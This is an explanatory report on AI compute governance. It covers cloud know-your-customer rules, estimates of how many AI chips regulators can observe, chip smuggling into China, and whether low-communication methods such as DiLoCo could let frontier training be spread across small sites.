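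Seferis and Fist identify several trends that could defeat detection. They cite estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so regulators would have to keep revising the thresholds. Distributed training that needs almost no communication between sites would be a more serious problem, because providers would have little evidence that the jobs were connected. The experiments Seferis and Fist cite used only 32 chips and small models, and they thought it unclear whether the methods would scale. They say that if the methods did scale, checks built into the chips might become necessary.

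Their last concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Removing the safety training from such a model takes little computing, so there may be no large run to detect.

### Where the information stops

A developer that owns its cluster has no cloud provider to report it. Heim and colleagues point out that the record keeper and the company under scrutiny are then essentially the same, so they have an incentive to collude on false reports. Close partnerships between developers and cloud companies raise a similar concern. Egan and Heim suggest that KYC-style record keeping could extend to large technology companies' own computing, but leave the details to further research. Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower protection and, where necessary, direct inspections. Without such measures, better records at cloud companies would reveal less about developers rich enough to build their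 own clusters than about those who rent.

Users may also get access to chips through other companies. Tan describes a case, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2025, in which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Such rentals were legal at the time. INF Tech's chips come to about seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so a similar arrangement would now need a licence, provided the data centre correctly identified its customer.

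Even when a provider has the relevant records, authorities may never see them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, although US export rules barred it from buying them directly. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, the case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

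Amazon must have had billing records for those chips, whether or not it knew who the end user was. But it had no binding duty to verify its customers or share what it knew with the government. The journalists were also somewhat lucky that the university's purchases left public records, since a private company's might not have.

According to Tan, one reason to leave Chinese customers in American clouds is that US intelligence agencies may be able to watch them there. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, but they are technically able to. It is unclear how useful this intelligence is, and driving Chinese developers to foreign providers could end its collection.

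### Privacy and cost

Critics see know-your-customer rules as a step towards government surveillance of private computing. The contribution in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that the government would receive information about customers but not see the content of their work. Banks already have similar duties.

That reply is stronger for identity checks than for workload classification, because Heim and colleagues concede that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data. They would limit the checks to the few companies that use enough computing to train frontier models. Providers would keep most records themselves and report only large runs or suspected violations. Heim and colleagues note that critics considered the Commerce Department's 2024 plan to check every foreign customer ineffective against cyberattacks and bad for privacy and American competitiveness.

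Foreign customers have particular reason to worry about how the US government might use the records. Heim and colleagues cite 2022 US orders that required Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. The European Court of Justice has also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for customers in allied countries, providers could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the United States.

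Cloud companies would bear most of the burden of vetting customers, partly because BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware rules. Tan suggests applying strict checks to customers with known links to restricted companies, and auditing others once they exceed a computing threshold. This would spare most customers, but host countries could still object to American rules on their territory, and data centres abroad might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export, which limits that risk for now.

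## What share of the world's AI chips can regulators observe?

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so most of it is easy to trace to an owner. But public datasets can match only 10% to 20% of it to a particular machine, and outsiders know what the chips are doing in far fewer cases. The share regulators can observe depends on whether they need to know that a chip exists, where it is, who owns it, who is using it, or what it is being used for.

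### Counting the chips that exist

Estimates of the world total usually start from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with published revenue, which it puts at $102.3 billion for computing products in the year to January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each type's share by its price to estimate the number of chips. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their speeds on 8-bit arithmetic.

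Most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has mostly indirect evidence.

Factory output provides a check on estimates of AI chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging the leading designers consume. A sales estimate that implies more packaging than TSMC could supply must be wrong.

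Epoch AI's total includes chips that owners have retired. This has a limited effect because recent sales are much larger than older ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total also includes some chips that have been delivered but not yet installed.

The total of around 20 million H100-equivalents is roughly right for the end of 2025. The five designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If sales kept growing at the same pace, they shipped almost 22 million more by September 2026, bringing the total to a little over 40 million. But the best estimates of ownership and smuggling stop at the end of 2025, so 20 million is the better figure to compare them with.

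### From a country to a workload

Customs records show roughly which countries the chips went to, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger by number of chips, about 18%, but many of its chips are slower models.

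Locating the buildings that house AI chips is much harder. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers as of early 2025. It included 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Coverage of individual companies ranged from 43% for Meta to zero for Apple. The dataset covered 10% to 20% of China's computing power. A listed cluster may also lack a confirmed location. According to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, 482 of the 786 clusters in one version of Epoch AI's dataset had both a confirmed location and performance data.

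Coverage was better for the machines regulators care about most. The dataset had a matching supercomputer for about half of the largest training runs that Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI's list would also have missed any run known only to its developer.

The largest sites have since become easier to spot. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Abilene now has about 1 million. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had roughly 700,000, according to Epoch AI's mid-2026 figure. Together, these three sites account for about 7% of the world total.

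More is known publicly about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71% of computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone holds around 25%, about three-quarters of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the public doesn't know where most of them were. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also includes estimates for other large cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers. The rest is grouped as "Other", for which Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown.

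A chip's owner may not be its user. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, its other products and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing five frontier developers use for research, training and inference combined. For OpenAI, the *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting the company's annual power figures into chip counts by assuming that the chips added each year resemble the mix Nvidia sold that year. This gives a plausible total, but it does not identify which chips OpenAI uses.

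Public evidence is scarcest about workloads. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the training hardware of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, using the models' documentation, code pages and papers. DeepSeek, for instance, has reportedly trained on Huawei's Ascend chips but has not said so in its technical reports. These developers publish their models for anyone to download, and more secretive companies probably don't disclose more.

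### Smuggling into China

Using two methods, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method starts with chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. This method gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

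The second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each most likely selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports brought the estimate to 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but they are not fully independent because both rely on investigative journalism, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The detection rate is also little more than an informed guess. If investigators find 80% of smuggled chips, the true total is not far above the known cases, but if they find 10%, it is several times higher.

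Other estimates differ partly because they assume a different mix of chips:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, built on the first estimate to make a projection for 2025. Its count of 378,000 chips is fairly close to Epoch AI's 466,000. The gap in computing power is about twice as large because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were newer, faster models.

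The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is roughly 0.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips and whether the figure includes cooling. This figure does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate, since it comes almost a year later.

The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its next stop. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. But servers arriving via Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are that expensive. They estimate the trade at $11 billion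 or more in 2026. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

Documented chips add up to a tiny fraction of that. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese university purchases, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the trade statistics suggest the gap is enormous.

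Smuggled chips are already in the world total because Nvidia sold them, but they are listed under the wrong owner or country. Megaspeed, for example, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. An analyst relying on import records would have placed the other 50,000 in Southeast Asia. Nobody has shown publicly where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows that none reached China.

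### What else is out of sight

Chinese-made chips are a small part of the world's supply. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, less than 5% of Nvidia's 2.96 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. Regulators cannot learn where these chips go from US sales records. Epoch AI's sales total also leaves out Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors.

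Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is close to what Epoch AI's smuggling report implies China made or legally imported. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, close to the 10% from customs records. Cluster data are much less complete. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound and omit China from a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

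None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Fortune (2025). Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Outsiders can know where a data centre like this is and who owns it without knowing who is using it.

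Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that the United States will have six times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, or twelve times as much if Washington shuts down remote access and smuggling and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. If the American total is the same in both cases, remote access, smuggling and licensed H200s would provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms. Part of that half is legal and visible to regulators, because the H200s are exported under licence.

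Data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly already trying to sell their Nvidia chips because of the November 2026 rule, according to Nanos and colleagues. Many second-hand sales would make existing ownership records less reliable, at least for a while.

Epoch AI's ownership data has no separate category for government and military clusters. Chips that an agency buys directly probably fall under "Other", and chips it rents from Amazon or Microsoft count as the cloud company's. Both are included in the total, but nobody outside government can tell how many there are.

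The "Other" category also includes small owners. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, so its total excludes consumer graphics cards. Including them would lower the observable share, but this would matter for frontier training only if developers could make millions of scattered cards work together.

### What governments can demand

The US government could learn far more than the public, but it has asked for little information about clusters at home since President Trump revoked the 2023 order. It has a clearer claim to information about an Nvidia chip in Malaysia than about the same chip in Texas, because export law requires exporters to keep records and give them to BIS on request. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule also continues to apply to a restricted chip after somebody builds it into a foreign-made server.

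Enforcing that claim abroad requires help from host countries. In the rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export-control status. BIS may have a bigger problem using the powers it already has. Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until November 23, 2026, although Epoch AI had described the allegations in April. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

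China's government is probably in the best position to find smuggled chips. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, so a company could hardly refuse to say what is in its data centre. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, which gives owners little reason to hide them from the government. China's customs service also recorded the $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia. But these powers do not extend to an American cloud company, or to a Malaysian landlord with no Chinese business.

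The European Union has more power over models than over chips. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for information, including the computing used to train it, wherever the training took place. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy use. About 390 H100s would draw that much power, so the directive covers sites well below the American remote-access threshold. But it is meant to track energy, not AI chips or the people renting them, and it exempts data centres used only for defence and civil protection.

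### Multiplying through the levels

The table helps estimate the number of chips for which an observer knows the site, owner, user and workload. It adds these conditions in that order, and each percentage applies only to the chips that remain after the previous row.

The "US authority" is hypothetical. It has the power to question every American owner and cloud company, which no agency now does routinely.

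| What the observer knows | Public, low | Public, high | US authority, low | US authority, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 10% | 20% | 71% | 80% |
| Owner | 80% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| User | 40% | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| Workload | 5% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| **All four** | **0.16%** | **7.6%** | **24%** | **68%** |
| **H100-equivalents, out of 20 million** | **32,000** | **1.5 million** | **4.7 million** | **13.7 million** |

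Only the site row is based on much data. Its estimate for the public is the coverage range from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Its estimate for the authority starts from the 71% that the five big companies own, on the assumption that they know where their chips are. The other rows are rough guesses, and someone with better information should replace them.

Workload makes the most difference in both cases. For the public, the high workload value is ten times the low one, while no other row varies by more than a factor of two. For the authority, moving from the low to the high value raises the result by 80% for workload, 36% for the user and 13% for the site. So a government that can already question the big cloud companies would gain more from learning to classify workloads than from finding additional buildings.

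That advice applies only to the chips it can reach. Even in the authority's best case, the first row excludes 20% of the world's computing power, or 4 million H100-equivalents.

### How few chips one run needs

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run in 90 days, with chips again running at 40% of their rated speed. The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

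| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20 million | Share of 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 0.016% | 0.008% |
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 161,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A regulator who had accounted for 99% of the chips at the end of 2025 would still have missed 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough to train another Grok 4. The regulator would have needed to account for more than 99.8% to rule out a 10^26 FLOP training run by counting alone. The required share rises every year because the world's stock of chips grows while the threshold stays the same.

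Subtracting the observed chips from the estimated world total can't show whether a hidden cluster exists, because no existing estimate is nearly accurate enough. An error of only 5% in the world total would be a million H100-equivalents, about thirty times what a 10^26 run needs.

The number of unseen chips that one developer controls matters more. By Epoch AI's count, about 111,000 H100-equivalents are missing from Megaspeed's sites. In a single cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in 26 days. By contrast, one Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A developer would need more than a hundred such orders to collect 32,000 H100s. Chips spread among a hundred different buyers would pose the same kind of threat only if those buyers could train one model together.

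## Can frontier training be spread across many small sites?

Independent chip owners can train one model together over ordinary internet connections, but so far only at about a thousandth the scale of the largest frontier runs. Large AI companies have trained frontier models across several data centres, each large enough to detect. How much distributed training weakens the visibility assumption depends on how small the sites can be before model quality drops, and on who can gather enough of them.

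### Why chips usually sit close together

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Developers usually divide the work by data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. From that share it calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change. With M copies, a basic version of one step is:

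- g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M
- new θ = old θ − γ × g

Here θ is all the parameters, g₁ to g_M are the gradients, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. No copy can begin the next step until it has the average, and a long training run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

Suppose several sites train a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient takes up 140 GB. Sites commonly average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n sites, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient, which approaches 280 GB as n grows. A link of 10 gigabits per second needs 224 seconds to carry that much. If the calculations for one step take 10 seconds and the chips then wait for the transfer, they are idle about 96% of the time.

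If the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait 224 seconds, so idle time falls to about 4%. To match that while exchanging updates at every step, they would need a link 500 times as fast.

Home connections are far slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years at upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

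### Letting each site train alone for a while

Exchanging updates less often saves time, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them could produce a bad model. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method for combining them without much damage. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. Each round t works as follows:

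1. All k sites start with the same parameters, θ(t−1).
2. Site i trains its copy alone for H steps on its own data and ends up with θᵢ(t).
3. The site calculates how far its copy has moved: Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model: θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ). Every site receives the result and starts the next round.

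The simplest outer update is θ(t) = θ(t−1) − αΔ, where θ(t) is the shared model after round t, α is the step size, and Δ is the previous shared model minus the average of the sites' models. If α is 1, the new shared model is just that average. Douillard and colleagues got better results from Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

The main test used a small model of 150 million parameters and eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better predictions of the next word), compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing and data. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it used that computing for eight times as many updates on smaller batches, but this took eight times as long.

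Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made the model somewhat worse, raising perplexity by 2.9%. Giving each group a different kind of text made little difference by the end of training.

### Streaming and decoupled versions

The first version of DiLoCo still sent the whole model in one burst while every chip waited. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. They divided the model into fragments and exchanged one fragment at a time, which lowered the peak load on the link. They let the chips continue training while a fragment was in transit. They also compressed each number exchanged to four bits.

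"Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication" tested models of up to 4 billion parameters on two groups of chips. The longest test trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data and streaming DiLoCo about 11, a 400-fold reduction, and the two models had the same loss. The paper estimated that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, ordinary training would take 1,097 hours and streaming DiLoCo less than nine.

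In the 70-billion-parameter example, four-bit numbers would cut each exchange from 280 GB to 70 GB. Spread over 5,000 seconds of training, each exchange would need an average of about 110 megabits per second, a connection speed many offices already have. This assumes that model quality would not drop at that size with 500 steps between exchanges, but the tests were much smaller.

Larger models are also easier to spread across sites in one respect. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations, a model with 100 billion parameters needed no more bandwidth than one with 1 billion, because computing time grows faster than the amount of data to send as models get larger.

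Both versions still made every site keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removed that requirement. Each site, or "learner", trains continuously and reports its progress to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment of the model is due for an update, the synchroniser waits only for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, plus a short grace period if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that fails can copy the current model from another and rejoin.

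Much of the Decoupled DiLoCo paper is about hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. Ordinary training spent 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88%. The real training runs were much smaller than the simulated one. They produced models with up to 9 billion parameters, which scored about as well as models trained the ordinary way.

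The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), says this required 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centres can provide. The training was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same distances. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage because, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge, a company planning a large run would reserve much more bandwidth in advance.

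The results on leftover hardware may be a bigger problem for regulators. The system could mix two generations of Google's chips in one run and borrow idle chips for part of a run. Older or temporarily spare chips could therefore contribute to a large run, and a regulator who watches only the newest clusters would miss them.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, replaces exact synchronisation with approximate synchronisation, which handles delays better, and tests it on models with up to a billion parameters.

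### What scattering costs

Spreading training over more sites makes the model somewhat worse, though less so as models grow. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with DiLoCo, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss, with positive numbers meaning DiLoCo did worse.

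| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Researchers used results from smaller models to predict how larger ones would behave, then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters to check. DiLoCo beat ordinary training, as predicted, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

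Making up a one percent difference in loss takes a lot of computing, because loss falls slowly as computing is added. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing. If the penalty kept compounding at the same rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a centralised one to produce an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates a long way from eight copies and doesn't settle how much the penalty would shrink at frontier size. But if it is even roughly right, a developer who scatters a run would need several times as many chips or much more training time. The run would also cross a threshold counted in operations sooner than an equally capable centralised one.

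DiLoCo also needs more memory than ordinary training, which stores the parameters plus two further sets of numbers for the optimiser. DiLoCo adds the last shared version of the model and the outer optimiser's momentum, making five sets instead of three, or 66% more. Douillard and colleagues found that streaming avoids most of this increase on the chips, because they need only one fragment of the extra data at a time and the rest can sit in the server's cheaper memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the chips then need only about 2% more memory.

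The ordinary memory requirement is a bigger obstacle to small sites, because every DiLoCo site has to hold a complete copy of the model. By the same accounting, a 100-billion-parameter model and its optimiser data take up more than 1,100 GB, the memory of about 14 H100s. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, so each site would need 20 times as much. A network of home computers therefore couldn't train a model near that size unless the sites divided the model between them. The start-up Pluralis Research has done that, but Epoch AI puts its largest model at 8 billion parameters.

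### Big companies and big sites

Electricity gives large companies a different reason to spread training across sites. A utility may be able to supply 500 megawatts at each of several sites long before it can supply several gigawatts at one.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of new fibre-optic cable would connect them in a ring. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips, enough for 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, which is 100 times as many as in Grok 4's training run.

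This plan does without DiLoCo. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, and use enormous bandwidth to do it quickly:

- Each step would take about five seconds of calculation, so Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. At worst this would add five days to the run.
- Light in the cable would need 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 km, well within the limit.
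- A model with 72 trillion parameters would require a link of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.
- The cable and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

A regulator could easily find the 23 sites and the cable linking them. Even the smallest site would draw more than twice as much power as a cluster at the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 order, so each would have had to report on its own. The cable would need permits and trenches across several states.

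Companies have already taken smaller steps towards spreading out training. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-centre buildings, Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft plans to link its large AI sites in different regions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as other models trained across several data centres, at undisclosed distances.

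Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get the power. Long links between sites add points of failure, every site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. Above 10 gigawatts, it expects companies to spread training across sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

### The record over the internet

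Decentralised projects, which pool chips from independent contributors, work on a much smaller scale. The operation counts in the table use the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of Grok 4's total | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,300 | Approved contributors |
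| Consilience 40B (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/1,700 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,050 | Anyone |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind to date. Google DeepMind's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, published a month later, used smaller models.

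Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. At least 70 contributors took part over the run, with at most 20 contributing to any one update. A variant of DiLoCo compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146. The contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds over connections no faster than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Their chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, although Covenant-72B was seven times as large.

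When strangers can contribute, someone could send in junk or copy another contributor's work. A validator therefore tested a sample of updates to see whether they improved the model, and checked that each contributor had trained on its assigned data. A blockchain coordinated the network and rewarded contributors.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. INTELLECT-1 had scored 32.7%, and Consilience 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%, but it beat Covenant-72B on some other tests, such as common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in training data and methods. The best decentralised model was therefore roughly level with an open model released in 2023, almost three years earlier.

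Covenant-72B shows that strangers can train a fairly large model together. Its twenty contributors, with eight chips each, had the equivalent of about 400 H100s, roughly half of what the November 2026 export rule counts as significant. At the speed Lidin and colleagues report, a network of that size would take about 40 years to perform 10^26 operations. Frontier training would therefore need many more contributors, and it is unclear whether enough could be found.

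### How fast could these networks grow?

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that frontier training will be spread across many small sites, because of the number of chips required. To judge how many people might contribute, it looks at two earlier networks, including Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A network of that speed could complete a training run similar in size to GPT-4's, about 2 × 10^25 operations, in 100 days. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cautions that Folding@home's work was very different from AI training, so its speed does not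 carry over directly.

The second comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site that could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Since Covenant-72B's contributors also earned rewards through a blockchain, Bitcoin may be the better guide to what such a network could become, provided contributors could earn enough.

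Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that the current pace could last another three to six years. It expects the networks to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

The latest runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 had 15 months earlier, or about fivefold growth a year. At that rate, decentralised training would keep up with the frontier's growth but not close the gap. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to rely on 20-fold annual growth.

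Legal thresholds don't rise with the frontier, so decentralised training runs could reach them much sooner than they could catch up with the frontier. If the compute used in these runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a decentralised run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027 and 10^26 FLOP around the end of that year. With fivefold annual growth, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029.

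Grok 4 may also be the wrong comparison. Kaplan disclosed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. The largest decentralised run therefore used at most about 210 times less computing than those models. Better algorithms help decentralised projects too, but those projects would need Anthropic's methods and data to use their computing equally well.

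### Does this defeat compute rules?

In the autumn of 2024, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that it might be possible to spread frontier training across many small sites. He wrote that anyone who wants to avoid a know-your-customer rule can see from its threshold how small to make each piece of a run. He did not expect OpenAI or its main rivals to do this and worried more about unknown developers. He also thought decentralized training was very likely to advance because almost everyone in AI stood to gain from it, including big companies short of power, universities with a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers under export controls.

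Ball listed questions that were open at the time, including whether one training run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Covenant-72B has since been trained across data centres with different owners, and Decoupled DiLoCo has mixed two generations of the same company's chips. Neither came close to frontier scale, but both questions now look more like engineering problems than fundamental barriers.

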